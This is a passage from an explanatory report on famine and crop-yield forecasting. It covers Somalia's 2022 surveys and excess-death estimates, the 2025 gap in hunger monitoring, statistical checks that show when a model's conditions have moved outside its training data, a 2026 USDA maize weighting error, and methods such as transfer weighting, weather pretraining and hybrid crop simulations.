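| | Acute malnutrition, July | Acute malnutrition, October | Death rate, July | Death rate, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Baidoa and Burhakaba | 24.9% | 19.3% | 1.69 (1.04–2.75) | 1.16 (0.83–1.67) |
| Camps in Baidoa | 28.6% | 21.2% | 1.11 (0.75–1.64) | 1.84 (1.24–2.73) |
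| Famine threshold | 30% | 30% | 2 | 2 |

In October, malnutrition was well below the threshold in both groups. But the death rate in the camps had risen, and its confidence interval included 2 per 10,000 a day. The death rate among children under five in the camps had doubled, from 2.43 to 4.86 per 10,000 a day. Families attributed 60 percent of the reported deaths to suspected measles.

The surveys may also have missed the people in the worst condition. In the camps, interviewers used July's list of sites, which left out newer and unregistered ones. Interviewers also had little access to areas controlled by the armed group al-Shabab. The fall in rural malnutrition may partly reflect families taking their sickest children to the camps. The surveys therefore supported the committee's conclusion that the surveyed groups were not in famine more strongly than they would have supported a claim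 that nobody was.

Its members also stressed that the crisis had not eased. The Irish Times' *Somalia in crisis but not yet at famine levels* (2022) reports that Somalia's analysts again projected famine for April to June 2023, with 727,000 people in Phase 5, up from 214,000 in late 2022. The committee declined to endorse that projection because rain, prices and funding were too uncertain, but called famine "a strong possibility" if aid did not grow.

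### Counting the deaths

Later estimates show that many people died in Somalia without a famine declaration. UNICEF's *New study finds that 43,000 “excess deaths” may have occurred in 2022* gave a first figure for that year. In *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024*, Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues (2026) estimate 36,200 deaths for 2022 and 71,100 (range 28,200 to 125,100) from January 2022 to June 2024.

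They began with 496 household surveys and fitted a regression that predicts death rates from a drought index, malnutrition admissions, and measles and malaria cases. They applied it to every district and month, multiplied by population, and subtracted the deaths expected at the rates of a calmer period, January 2015 to July 2016. The estimate of excess deaths rises to 104,700 if 2020–21 is used as the calmer period instead. The model was inaccurate in Bay, the region that contains Baidoa and Burhakaba, so its estimates for the area of the projected famine are among the weaker ones.

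Children's share of the deaths is especially uncertain. The researchers estimate that 64,500 of the 71,100 deaths, or 91 percent, were among children under five. UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related “excess” deaths may have occurred* (2025) had put it at about 40 percent of the same total. The researchers modelled child deaths and all deaths separately, which they say may exaggerate the difference between age groups. For the first half of 2024, for example, they estimate 10,100 excess deaths among young children but 3,600 fewer deaths than expected in the whole population.

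These estimates compare the drought with a period of no drought, so they cannot show how many lives the aid saved. That would require estimating deaths in the same drought without the extra aid, and the model has no data on food or cash deliveries. The toll was far below the 256,000 deaths that researchers attribute to the famine of 2010–12. In September 2022 the committee had warned that even without a famine, deaths might reach the 2011 level. The death toll alone can't show whether the aid prevented that or the committee was too pessimistic.

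In February 2026, Somalia's government activated its National Preparedness Plan for the first time, using monitoring data to release $50 million from a World Bank crisis fund, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark*. The European Union added €63 million. The risk of famine has since receded, but that doesn't show whether the early funding was responsible.

### Telling a false alarm from a famine averted

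The best evidence would come from rerunning a projection after the event, using the rain and prices that actually occurred but keeping the original assumption about aid. If the rerun still shows famine, aid probably prevented it. If it doesn't, the forecast of rain or prices was wrong. Berry and colleagues did something similar when they gave their maize regression the actual weather of 2012. A rerun is harder for famine because FEWS NET and IPC analysts rely on judgement, and people who know the outcome can't easily set it aside. Another team could do it without being told the outcome if the original analysts had recorded their assumptions as numbers. In December 2022 the committee asked Somalia's analysts to record the assumptions in their 2023 projection this way.

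Comparing places that received different amounts of aid can also help distinguish a prevented famine from a false alarm. If aid prevented a famine, malnutrition should fall first where aid arrived and keep rising elsewhere, but if the alarm was false, it should fall in both. The Somali evidence is mixed. Between July and October 2022, malnutrition fell both in the camps and in the countryside, where agencies delivered less aid. Within the camps, 24 percent of recently arrived children were malnourished, compared with 19.5 percent of those who had been there longer and had better access to aid. That difference could be due to chance, and new arrivals may have been worse off because of the journey. In areas that aid workers could barely reach, people described the worst hunger they had ever known, but armed groups were also restricting movement there.

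Aid probably prevented some deaths, and the rains were also less bad than forecast, but how much each contributed is unknown. Analysts could make future cases easier to judge by publishing two projections, one with the aid they expect and one without it. Evaluators could then score the projection whose assumption about aid was closer to what was delivered, and pool the results over many warnings.

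### The gap of 2025

All these checks depend on regular assessments, and in 2025 many of them stopped. FEWS NET went offline in January, when the US government paused foreign aid. The interruption lasted through June and disrupted the February and June reports, leaving one regular cycle that year instead of three. The World Food Programme's household interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. In 2026 the Global Report on Food Crises selected 65 countries and territories, 18 of which had no usable data on acute hunger. The World Bank estimates that about 44 million of the 335 million people living in crisis-affected areas, or 13 percent, were in such countries, although its article also gives the share outside official monitoring as nearly one in three.

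The gap harms machine-learned models because many rely on the last recorded phase, and during 2025 FEWS NET's last regular classification could be up to a year old. Restrictions on data collection also cause some of the gaps, so the missing data are not a random sample and probably include some of the hungriest places.

Developers could fill the gap with IPC classifications, but a model trained on FEWS NET data would then be using labels produced by a different process. In Somalia, the two systems' average current phases are nearly the same, so the switch might do little harm there. The switch would matter more for anything that uses their projections, because FEWS NET projects Emergency much more often than the IPC does.

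Fewer surveys could also change the labels that remain. If analysts undercount more when their data are noisy, as the *Nature Food* study suggests, cutting surveys could lower a district's recorded phase even if hunger there has not changed. A model would treat the lower phase as an improvement. This concept shift would not show up in the weather or price data.

FEWS NET has since resumed work. In June 2026, Button described monthly estimates of the number of people who will need aid, and in November the network was again projecting Emergency conditions in northern Ethiopia. The surveys have recovered less. In March 2026, only two of 18 countries in West and Central Africa could collect new data for their regional analysis. In some countries, agencies have disbanded networks of interviewers that took years to build. Analysts can still reconstruct some of what happened in 2025 from prices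 and satellite images, but they can't recover children's weights that nobody measured at the time.

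## Detecting that a model has left its training conditions

A model can give a plausible forecast even for a season unlike any in its training data, so forecasters need some other sign that the forecast may be unreliable. The model's own uncertainty range is a poor guide. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) gives an example in which a random forest's prediction intervals stay the same width however far the inputs move beyond the training data.

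The main checks are listed here in roughly the order in which a forecaster could use them.

| Question | Earliest answer | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Is this season's weather unlike the training seasons? | During the season | Covariate shift |
| Has the weather record been drifting? | Before the season | Slow covariate shift |
| Are forecast errors growing, or all in one direction? | After several harvests | Either kind of shift |
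| Do events happen as often as the forecasts imply? | After many seasons | Poor calibration |

### Range checks before harvest

The simplest check asks whether each input lies within the range of the training data. A z-score adds a sense of scale:

z = (this season's value − training mean) / training standard deviation

In the invented district whose training seasons were spread evenly from 0 to 60 degree-days, a season with 120 has a z-score of about 5. Gupta and colleagues calculated z-scores for the 2012 drought in the Corn Belt and found that potential evaporation and the dryness of the air were far from normal, but rainfall was not. A forecaster who checked only rainfall would have seen no reason to doubt the model.

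Checking every input against its training range causes false alarms. In an unchanging climate, a new season has a 2 in 33 chance of setting a record high or low for any one input, compared with 32 earlier seasons. With 16 independent inputs, the chance that at least one sets a record is 63 percent. Weather variables tend to move together, so the real figure is lower, but a model with many inputs will still raise an alarm in many ordinary years.

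Range checks also miss new combinations of familiar values, such as a hot, dry year in a place whose hot years have all been wet.

### Distance from the nearest familiar season

Meyer and Pebesma's dissimilarity index (DI) can catch such combinations. It first converts each input to a z-score and multiplies it by the input's importance in the model, w. The distance between two seasons a and b is then:

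d(a, b) = √ Σ wⱼ² (aⱼ − bⱼ)²

The index for a new season is its distance from the nearest training season, divided by the average distance between training seasons:

DI = d(new, nearest) / d̄

In this invented example, a model was trained on six seasons and has two equally important inputs (w = 1 for both). This year's heat is 1.2 and its rainfall is −1.2, so neither is unusual.

| Training season | Heat (z) | Rain (z) | Distance from this year |
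|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.61 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.72 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.72 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −1.4 | 2.21 |
| 6 | −1.4 | −1.0 | 2.61 |

This year is 1.72 from the nearest training season, and the training seasons are 1.94 apart on average, so this year's dissimilarity index (DI) is 1.72 / 1.94 = 0.89. To judge whether that is high, the forecaster calculates the DI of each of the six training seasons, using its distance to the nearest of the other five. All six have a DI of 0.29, so this year is about three times as far from the nearest training season as any training season is from its nearest neighbour.

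Meyer and Pebesma define a model's area of applicability as the places where the dissimilarity index (DI) stays below a cut-off taken from the training data. Inside it, they expect the model's error to match its error in testing. Their 2020 preprint set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the training data's DI values. The version published in 2021 uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, according to *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models.

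"Predicting into unknown space?" (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) uses a dissimilarity index (DI), which measures how far new conditions are from the training data, to mark the area where a model's test error should still apply. The method was tested on 972 simulated mapping tasks, in which random forests learned from 25 to 100 points in Europe. On average, the error inside the area matched the test error, while the error outside was considerably larger. In one example, where the outcome ran from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.08 in testing, 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The DI had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual error. The disagreement between the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, showed a quite different pattern.

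The cut-off for the dissimilarity index (DI) depends on how the modeller tested the model. If a yield model's training data include hundreds of counties per year, each county's nearest neighbour is probably another county in the same drought, so the training values of the DI will be close to zero. The modeller should hold out whole years and measure distances only between different years. Meyer and Pebesma found the same effect with points clustered in space. Random testing gave an error of 0.021 that held only close to the training points, whereas holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 that held over a much larger area.

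The index has several weaknesses for harvest forecasting:

- It uses only the nearest training point. One drought like 1988 in the record makes a similar drought look familiar, although a single season is thin evidence of how crops respond. The researchers' software now also measures how densely the training points are packed around a new one, according to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024).
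- It depends on the model's own importance weights. In the example, heat and rain rose and fell together, so a model could have ignored rain without losing accuracy. With a weight of zero on rain, this year's DI falls to 0.15, below the 0.29 of the training seasons, and the hot, dry year passes the check.
- A high value shows that the model lacks evidence, not that its forecast is wrong.
- The simulated outcomes depended almost entirely on the inputs. Harvests also depend on pests, seed and farmers' decisions, so the link between the index and the actual error should be weaker.

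Checks on a model's inputs cannot detect concept shift caused by something the inputs do not describe. If fertiliser becomes unaffordable, for example, a weather-based model's DI does not change. Checking variables that the model does not use can help. *Domain Adaptation for Big Data in Agricultural Image Analysis* (2025) reports that unusual wetness in parts of the Corn Belt in 2019 weakened the link between a satellite measure of the crop and its yield. A model that relied on satellite data alone could have missed the change, but rainfall records would have shown that the season was unusual.

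### Comparing whole distributions

Two-sample tests ask whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one input at a time and finds the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the old and new data. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs at once. It scores the similarity of any two data points, a and b, from nearly 0 for very different points to 1 for identical ones:

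k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The test statistic is then:

MMD² = average k within the old data + average k within the new data − 2 × average k between old and new

If the two sets come from the same distribution, points are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the statistic is close to zero. To find out how large it could be by chance, the analyst shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times, recalculating the statistic after each shuffle.

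*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods for detecting distribution shift on sets of small, altered images. The tests worked best when run on the outputs of an already trained classifier instead of on the raw images. This would work less well for a tree-based yield model, whose outputs would show a hot year but not how far the heat exceeded the range in its training data.

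Rabanser and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell old data from new. If it does better than chance on examples it has not seen, the data have shifted, and the examples it most confidently labels "new" show what has changed. They stress that many shifts are harmless and that nobody can measure the harm without true outcomes. They suggest obtaining outcomes for the most unfamiliar examples first. A crop agency could do this by sending field teams to the most unusual districts before the harvest.

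### A thousand counties, one drought

These tests assume that the data points are independent. Counties in the same season are not, because they share its weather. Let ρ be the correlation between any two counties in the same season. The number of independent observations that n counties are worth, when an analyst estimates an average from them, is:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between counties | What 1,000 counties in one season are worth |
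|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 observations |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

More counties hardly help, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

A test for distribution shift is useless if it ignores the correlation between counties in the same season. Suppose an analyst compares one season's 1,000 counties with 32,000 records from 32 earlier seasons, and half of the variation in heat is common to all counties in a season. If the records were independent, a gap of 4.4 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions would be significant. But even an average season shows a gap of about 8 points, because its counties resemble one another more than counties drawn from 32 different years do, so the test would indicate a shift every year.

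The valid alternative is to shuffle whole seasons instead of counties. With 32 old seasons and one new one, there are only 33 ways to choose which season is "new", so the lowest possible p-value is 1/33, or 3 percent, which is just low enough for a single test at the 5 percent level. If the analyst tests 16 inputs and applies the standard correction for multiple tests, each needs a p-value below about 0.3 percent, which would take a record of about 320 seasons. With only one new season, a distance such as the DI is therefore more useful than a significance test, as long as the forecaster treats it as a description and not as proof.

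### Trends and breaks in long records

Trend tests use the order of the seasons, which two-sample tests ignore. The Mann–Kendall test compares every pair of seasons, adding 1 if the later value is higher and subtracting 1 if it is lower. Thirty seasons give 435 pairs, and the trend is significant at the 5 percent level if about 63 percent or more of them go the same way. The test assumes no particular distribution, and one extreme year has little influence because the size of the differences doesn't count.

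Pettitt's test looks for a single break. For each possible break year t, it compares every season up to t with every season after it:

U(t) = Σ sign(xⱼ − xᵢ), for all i ≤ t < j

The year with the largest absolute value of U is the most likely break. The test's p-value accounts for the analyst's search for that year, unlike the p-value from an ordinary before-and-after comparison.

Both tests are slow to detect even a severe change. In the invented district, average rainfall fell from 100 to 80 mm, a drop of one standard deviation. If the record holds 30 seasons from before the drop, Pettitt's test would typically give a p-value of about 0.2 after ten drier seasons. The result would take about 15 drier seasons to become significant, and the district's forecasters would be using the wrong normal throughout.

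The tests assume that seasons are independent, so natural swings that last for decades cause false alarms. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.3, 30 seasons give about as precise an estimate of the mean as 16 independent ones. Both tests respond to gradual trends and sudden steps, so a significant result does not show which occurred. They also assume that measurement methods stayed the same, but new rain gauges can produce a break in the record even when the climate is stable.

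Forecasters can apply the same tests to their models' past errors. A trend in rainfall points to covariate shift, while a trend in the errors made under familiar weather points to concept shift.

### Checks that need the harvest

Once official yields arrive, the forecaster can compare them with the forecasts. A single large error says little, because every model has bad years. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up errors that go in the same direction:

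C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + e(t) − 0.5)

Here e(t) is the forecast minus the actual yield, divided by the model's usual error. Subtracting 0.5 each season keeps small random errors from adding up. If a model starts to forecast too high by one usual error every season, an alarm set at C = 4 goes off after about eight seasons on average. Setting the alarm at 2 shortens the wait to about four seasons, but a sound model then triggers a false alarm about once in 40 seasons instead of once in 340. With the alarm at 2, an agency monitoring 40 unrelated regions would have about one false alarm a year.

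Machine-learning engineers use similar tools, called drift detectors, on streams of data. The Drift Detection Method, for example, tracks the share of wrong classifications and raises an alarm when it climbs three standard deviations above its lowest level. It usually starts only after 30 cases. A bank screening card payments collects 30 cases within seconds, but a model that makes one national harvest forecast a year needs 30 years.

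Some crops give faster feedback. *Agent-Based Post-Hoc Correction of Agricultural Yield Forecasts* (2026) uses weekly yields to correct a forecast for bias during the season, but only if the mean error exceeds 0.3 times the mean absolute error. This filter is fairly weak early in the season. After ten weeks of purely random errors, the mean error would exceed this threshold in one direction or the other about 45 percent of the time.

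Error monitoring only works for models that had real skill to begin with. For maize yield anomalies, the best median correlation that Kallenberg and colleagues found was only 0.16. If a model with that correlation lost all its skill, its typical error on anomalies would rise by about 1 percent, which no monitor could distinguish from ordinary variation.

Another outcome check compares the yields themselves. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) trained yield models on some African countries, tested them on another, and compared the countries' yields using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The models did worst in Nigeria and Rwanda, whose yields differed most from the training data, and best in Kenya and Tanzania, whose yields were almost identical to each other (a divergence of 0.001). Rwanda's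 average was 4.0 tonnes per hectare and Nigeria's 1.3. The check cannot give a warning in a country without yield records, where a forecaster would most want to use a model trained elsewhere. Nigeria's poor result may also be partly due to its data, which used the centres of administrative areas instead of field locations.

Outcome checks detect both kinds of shift but do not distinguish between them. Comparing the errors with the DI helps to do so. If the errors grow only in seasons with a high DI, the model is probably extrapolating badly. If they also grow in seasons that closely resemble the training data, the relation between weather and yield has probably changed.

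### Checking forecast probabilities

Forecasts that give a probability need a different check. A reliability diagram groups past forecasts by probability, such as all those near 20 percent, and plots how often the event followed in each group against the forecast probability. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie along the diagonal, but they scatter widely when there are few forecasts. If a group contains ten independent forecasts of 20 percent, anywhere from zero to four events would be unsurprising even with perfect calibration.

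The Brier score, where lower is better, sums up performance in one number. For a forecaster who always says p when the event's true frequency is o, its expected value has two parts:

Brier score = (p − o)² + o(1 − o)

The expected Brier score of a constant forecast is the sum of a penalty for poor calibration and a term that depends on how predictable the event is, which no constant forecast can avoid. Suppose drought used to strike one year in five and a model correctly said 20 percent, for an expected score of 0.16. If the frequency rises to 35 percent and the model still says 20 percent, the score worsens to 0.25. A model that correctly switched to 35 percent would score 0.2275. Three-quarters of the apparent deterioration therefore comes from the climate and only a quarter from the model's mistake. Forecasters who compare Brier scores across decades should look at calibration separately.

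### How many seasons it takes

Suppose a model gives a district a 20 percent chance of crop failure each season, but the true frequency has risen to 35 percent. A forecaster wants at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of noticing the error. With p₀ = 0.20 and p₁ = 0.35, the standard formula for the number of seasons is:

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

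n = [0.658 + 0.401]² / 0.0225 ≈ 50

The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 56. The table shows how little a shorter record can reveal.

| Seasons | Failures expected at 20% | Failures expected at 35% | Failures needed to raise the alarm | Chance of noticing the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 25% |
| 20 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 40% |
| 30 | 6 | 10.5 | 11 | 49% |
| 56 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 17 | 81% |

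After 30 seasons, the forecaster would still have an even chance of noticing the error. The calculation also assumes that the true frequency stays at 35 percent for more than half a century, and climate change has put that kind of stability in doubt.

Adding districts shortens the wait only if their seasons differ. If the correlation between 100 districts' outcomes is 0.5, they provide about as much information as two independent observations per season, and the test takes 28 seasons. With twenty countries whose weather is unrelated, it would take only three. The gain would be smaller in practice because a strong El Niño affects many countries at once. Pooling also tests forecasts only on average, so a model that is too confident in one country and too cautious in another can pass.

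### A processing fault that resembled a change in the crop

The checks so far take the data as correct. In September 2026, USDA published a maize estimate distorted by a processing fault.

USDA cut its forecast of the 2026 national maize yield from 180.7 bushels per acre in August to 178.5 in September, then raised it to 181.2 on 9 October. (One bushel of maize per acre is about 0.063 tonnes per hectare.) The September cut had seemed plausible because the August figure relied on what farmers expected to harvest, and staff's counts of plants and ears enter the forecast only in September, as Ibendahl (2026) explains in *A Pre- and Post-Report Look at the 2026 U.S. Corn Yield*. Pro Farmer (2026), a farm news and advisory service, had also estimated just 173.2 after touring thousands of fields in August. After the October increase, people began to ask why the two USDA reports differed so much.

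On 23 October, USDA corrected the September figures because its staff had used the wrong acreage weights to combine measurements from irrigated and non-irrigated fields in Kansas and Nebraska. The table gives yields in bushels per acre, based on an American Farm Bureau Federation analysis in *Crop Report Revisions Show Why Accuracy Is Needed* (The Farmer's Exchange, 2026).

| | September, as published | September, corrected | October |
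|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | 177 | 182 | 188 |
| Kansas | 121 | 118 | 125 |
| United States | 178.5 | 178.8 | 181.2 |

Wrong weights can change an average without any change in the crop. If irrigated fields yield 90 bushels more than the others, giving them a weight 5.6 percentage points too low reduces the state's average by 5 bushels, the size of Nebraska's error. Nebraska's published yield rose by 11 bushels between September and October, but 5 of those came from the weighting error. In Kansas, the error hid 3 bushels of a 7-bushel rise. The errors largely cancelled out nationally, and most of the fall from August to September was real.

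A range check would probably have missed the fault, because it changed each state's figure by less than 3 percent. A break test on the published series could have flagged Nebraska in October, but it would have dated the jump to the wrong month and not shown its cause. The most useful check would have been to examine irrigated and non-irrigated fields separately. If neither group's average has changed much but the combined figure has, the weights are probably wrong. Forecasters who retrain or monitor a model on official yields need such checks too, since a fault in the records looks like concept shift.

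USDA screened its November report with an AI tool it built itself. Under Secretary Scott Hutchins said the tool would have flagged the September error, according to EconoTimes' *USDA Plans AI Check for November Crop Report After Corn Data Error* (2026). USDA already knew what the error was when it reached that conclusion. A fairer test would also count how often the tool flags reports that have no errors. The department has also added checks of the acreage weights, which address the September error directly.

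### Use in practice

Few yield forecasters appear to use these methods routinely to detect distribution shift. The published examples from 2025 and 2026 are mostly research. Gupta and colleagues measured how far 2012 lay from earlier years, but they did so long after the drought, in a study of how to improve yield models. *Dynamic TMoE* (2026) uses MMD to compare recent data with a past window, but it is a general method for forecasting time series. USDA's tool is in operational use, but it detects anomalies in a report, not seasons unlike any in a model's training data.

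Published checks of food security projections mostly compare them with later classifications, often years afterwards. It is less clear whether any agency routinely checks the inputs to its hunger models before issuing a forecast.

Meyer and Pebesma recommend publishing the area of applicability alongside every prediction map. Their software is free, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A yield forecaster already has everything the calculation needs, namely the training data, this season's inputs and the importance of each input in the model.

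## Methods that keep forecasts usable as conditions change

Forecasters still have to advise the agriculture ministry when a season is unlike the data their model was trained on. Some methods change the seasons or inputs a model learns from. Others leave the model unchanged and either widen the range around its forecast or withhold the forecast. Most of these methods have been tested in the real world during only one severe drought.

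### Giving bad years more weight

Droughts are rare in any record, so a model fitted in the usual way mostly reflects normal seasons. The easiest remedy is to count the bad years several times when fitting. This helps when the model is too simple to capture how the crop responds. For example, a straight line can't match a curved response everywhere, and giving hot years extra weight makes the line fit those years better but increases its errors in ordinary years.

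Weighting adds no new seasons, however. Suppose four bad years in a record of 32 each count seven times, which gives them half of the total weight. With w for the weight of each season, the fit is about as precise as one based on this number of equally weighted seasons:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 56² / 224 = 14

TrAdaBoost.R2, the transfer-learning method that Gupta and colleagues used, sets the weights automatically. The modeller divides the data into a target group, which should resemble the coming season, and a source group of all other years. The algorithm fits a regression and expresses each record's error as a fraction e of the largest error. It then multiplies the weight of each source record by β^e and that of each target record by β^(−e), where β lies between 0 and 1, and fits again. If β is 0.5 and e is 0.8, a source record falls to 57 percent of its weight and a target record rises to 174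 percent. Old seasons that don't fit the pattern in the target group gradually lose influence, so the method offers some protection against concept shift as well as covariate shift.

For the 2012 drought, the researchers put four earlier bad years (1983, 1988, 1993 and 2002) and the five most recent years in the target group. Adding the bad years barely helped in tests on 2012, possibly because 1993 was a year of heavy rain in the Midwest, so the group mixed a flood year with drought years. The method also did worse than a plain Lasso regression in the normal year of 2013, with an R² of 0.36 against 0.40. The evidence for weighting is weak, and a forecaster who uses it has to know in advance what kind of bad year is coming.

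### Learning about weather before learning about yields

Yield records are short, but weather records cover every place and every week. Pretraining uses the weather records to teach a network how weather behaves before it is trained on yields. In *VITA*, Hasan, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2025) pretrained a network on satellite-based records of 31 weather variables across the Americas from 1984 to 2022, hiding 10 to 25 of the variables and having the network estimate them from the rest. They then trained it on maize and soybean yields in 763 Corn Belt counties, using only six weather variables and each county's yields in the previous six years.

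The network has to infer the 25 missing variables, such as soil dryness, from the six it receives. Pretraining also exposes it to far more kinds of weather than the yield records contain, which can reduce errors from covariate shift. Because the pretraining data include no yields, pretraining can't teach the network what unprecedented heat does to maize or protect against concept shift.

For each crop, the main test covered the five years between 2000 and 2018 when yields were furthest from their recent average. These include the drought years 2002, 2003 and 2012 but also very good years such as 2004 and 2009, so the scores measure more than performance in droughts. The table gives R² for some of the models and the typical maize error in tonnes per hectare.

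| Model | Maize | Maize error | Soybeans | Maize, weather to end of July | Soybeans, weather to end of July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.23 | 1.7 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 0.14 | 1.8 | 0.38 | not tested | not tested |
| GNN-RNN | 0.56 | 1.3 | 0.64 | not tested | not tested |
| Same network as VITA, simpler pretraining | 0.66 | 1.1 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| VITA | 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

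The soybean forecasts lose more when the weather data stop in July, because soybeans fill their pods in August.

Hasan and colleagues chose the network's settings by its results on these same extreme years, which favours VITA. The effect seems small, since VITA's R² for maize still averaged 0.70 across all 27 settings they tried. Building the seasonal cycle into pretraining raised R² from 0.71 to 0.73 at the best settings but made no difference on average across the 27.

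Without any pretraining, the average R² for maize was 0.47, and it varied widely with the settings. Pretraining on weather from Central and South America alone raised it to 0.63. This is the study's most persuasive result, because that version had no US weather to learn from and so could not have gained by seeing the test years' weather in advance. With a five-year gap between the training data and the test year, VITA's R² for maize in 2014–2018 fell from 0.83 to 0.80, while GNN-RNN's fell from 0.79 to 0.72.

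VITA also had the best score in Gupta and colleagues' separate test on 2012, though its lead over linear regression was smaller there. All this evidence comes from two crops in one well-documented region. Nobody has yet shown the same gain in a country with short yield records, where it would be most useful.

### Keeping only the drivers that hold up

A model can fail in a new climate because it relied on a variable that only correlated with the real cause. Dry seasons usually have dry air, so humidity can stand in for rainfall. But water vapour in the air tends to rise with warming, even where rainfall does not, so a model that had learned to associate moist air with good rain would then give forecasts that are too optimistic. In such a model, covariate shift in temperature looks like concept shift.

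Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven method for identifying climate drivers of agricultural yield failure*, looked for drivers that keep their predictive power across different periods. Each season in their data has 3,300 inputs, made up of ten weather variables for 330 days. Their method has three steps:

1. Generate 100 pools of candidate drivers from randomly chosen stretches of the season, such as mean rainfall from day 23 to day 72 after planting.
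2. From each pool, keep the ten candidates that best help a tree model predict blocks of three or four years left out of its training.
3. Group similar candidates from all the pools and merge the ten largest groups into ten final drivers.

A simple logistic regression then uses those ten drivers to estimate the probability of yield failure, defined as a yield in the lowest tenth of the training data.

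The researchers tested the method on maize yields from two crop simulations, pDSSAT and LPJmL, because the true causes of yield are known there. For example, neither simulation uses relative humidity, so selecting it as a driver is an error. They identified the drivers and fitted the regression on data from 1902–1937, then tested it on 1938–2016. The score in the next table is average precision, which is closely related to PR-AUC. The baseline is whichever of several standard sets of weather averages had the best test score.

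| Simulation | Later years, same areas | Later years, areas further south |
|---|---|---|
| pDSSAT, selected drivers | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| pDSSAT, best baseline | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| LPJmL, selected drivers | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| LPJmL, best baseline | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The selected drivers did better in three of the four comparisons, and their accuracy did not decline over the decades. Almost all of them were variables that the simulations use. The main exception was specific humidity, which appeared in 97 of 100 repeats for pDSSAT after the researchers removed the trend from the yields.

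Choosing candidates by random cross-validation instead of leaving out blocks of years let through many more false drivers, yet test scores fell only slightly. A forecaster who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the problem until the climate changed and the false drivers stopped varying with the real ones.

This test is easier than testing on 79 unseen years would normally be. The simulated area warmed until the late 1930s and then cooled for a while, so the training years already included a hot spell. The simulations also keep seed and farming methods constant, which rules out most concept shift.

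Sweet and colleagues then applied the method to real yields from 551 US counties, training on 1983–2007 and testing on 2008–2017. It selected four drivers, based on rainfall, hot days and the dryness of the air. The predicted share of counties with failed harvests had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual share. But the ten test years included one huge drought, in 2012, and a model could score that highly by getting little more than that year right. The fitted model missed the losses from heavy rain in 1993, though 1993 was in its training data, perhaps because it had no measure of soil moisture.

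### Combining simulation with machine learning

Crop simulations contain rules about plant growth that should, in principle, hold even in weather unlike any on record. Hybrid models are meant to combine these rules with the accuracy of machine learning. Usually, the modeller runs a simulation on the season's weather and feeds its outputs, such as soil water and leaf growth, to a machine-learned model. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which this improved yield predictions. Sweet and colleagues warn that a hybrid can do worse than machine learning alone if the simulation's rules are wrong.

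For rice, some of the crop simulation rules that a hybrid model would use are wrong in high heat, where the hybrid would need them most. *Vulnerability to high temperature shapes global warming impacts on rice yield* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked seven global crop simulations against 214 comparisons between heated and unheated plots in open fields. Each extra 24 hours at 30 to 35 °C cut measured yields by about 0.9 percent. Only three of the simulations showed a notable loss, of 0.1 to 0.4 percent. Above 35 °C, each extra 24 hours cut measured yields by 1.6 percent and simulated yields by 0.3 to 1.3 percent.

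The simulations captured some of the slowdown in plant growth, but most left out the damage that heat does to flowering and grain formation. They agreed with the experiments below 30 °C, so a test on mild seasons would not have revealed the problem.

Jian and colleagues corrected the simulations by replacing their response to heat above 30 °C with the one measured in the field, which they allowed to vary with the soil. The estimated loss of global rice yield from 1 °C of warming rose from 3.8 to 8.1 percent, and the loss in Pakistan, India and Bangladesh rose from 2.1 to 6.6 percent. The corrected figures leave out the cooling effect of irrigation, which could make the real losses on irrigated land smaller. They also describe long-term warming, and the researchers did not test whether the correction improves single-season forecasts.

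Whether machine learning can correct a crop simulation that underestimates heat damage depends on the type of machine-learning model. In an invented example, a simulation subtracts 0.3 percent of the yield for each hot day, but the true loss is 0.9 percent. A machine-learning model is trained to predict the gap between the two, using seasons with at most 10 hot days, when the gap reaches 6 percentage points. In a new season with 30 hot days, the gap is 18 points.

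| Method | Forecast loss after 30 hot days |
|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 9% |
| Simulation plus a tree model of the gap | at most 15% |
| Simulation plus a linear model of the gap | 27% |
| True loss | 27% |

The tree model keeps the gap at 6 points, and the linear model again depends on the true response being linear. Field experiments that heat plots beyond the local record, like those in the rice study, can supply the missing evidence before such a season occurs.

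### Borrowing harvests from similar countries

Forecasters can also learn about unfamiliar weather from countries where it is common. FEWS NET's scientists use data from other countries for a more basic reason, as some of the countries they monitor have few yield records. Conflict has left gaps in Somalia's records, for example. In 2024, a FEWS NET working group cleaned and published 4.7 million harvest results from 37 countries, according to Button.

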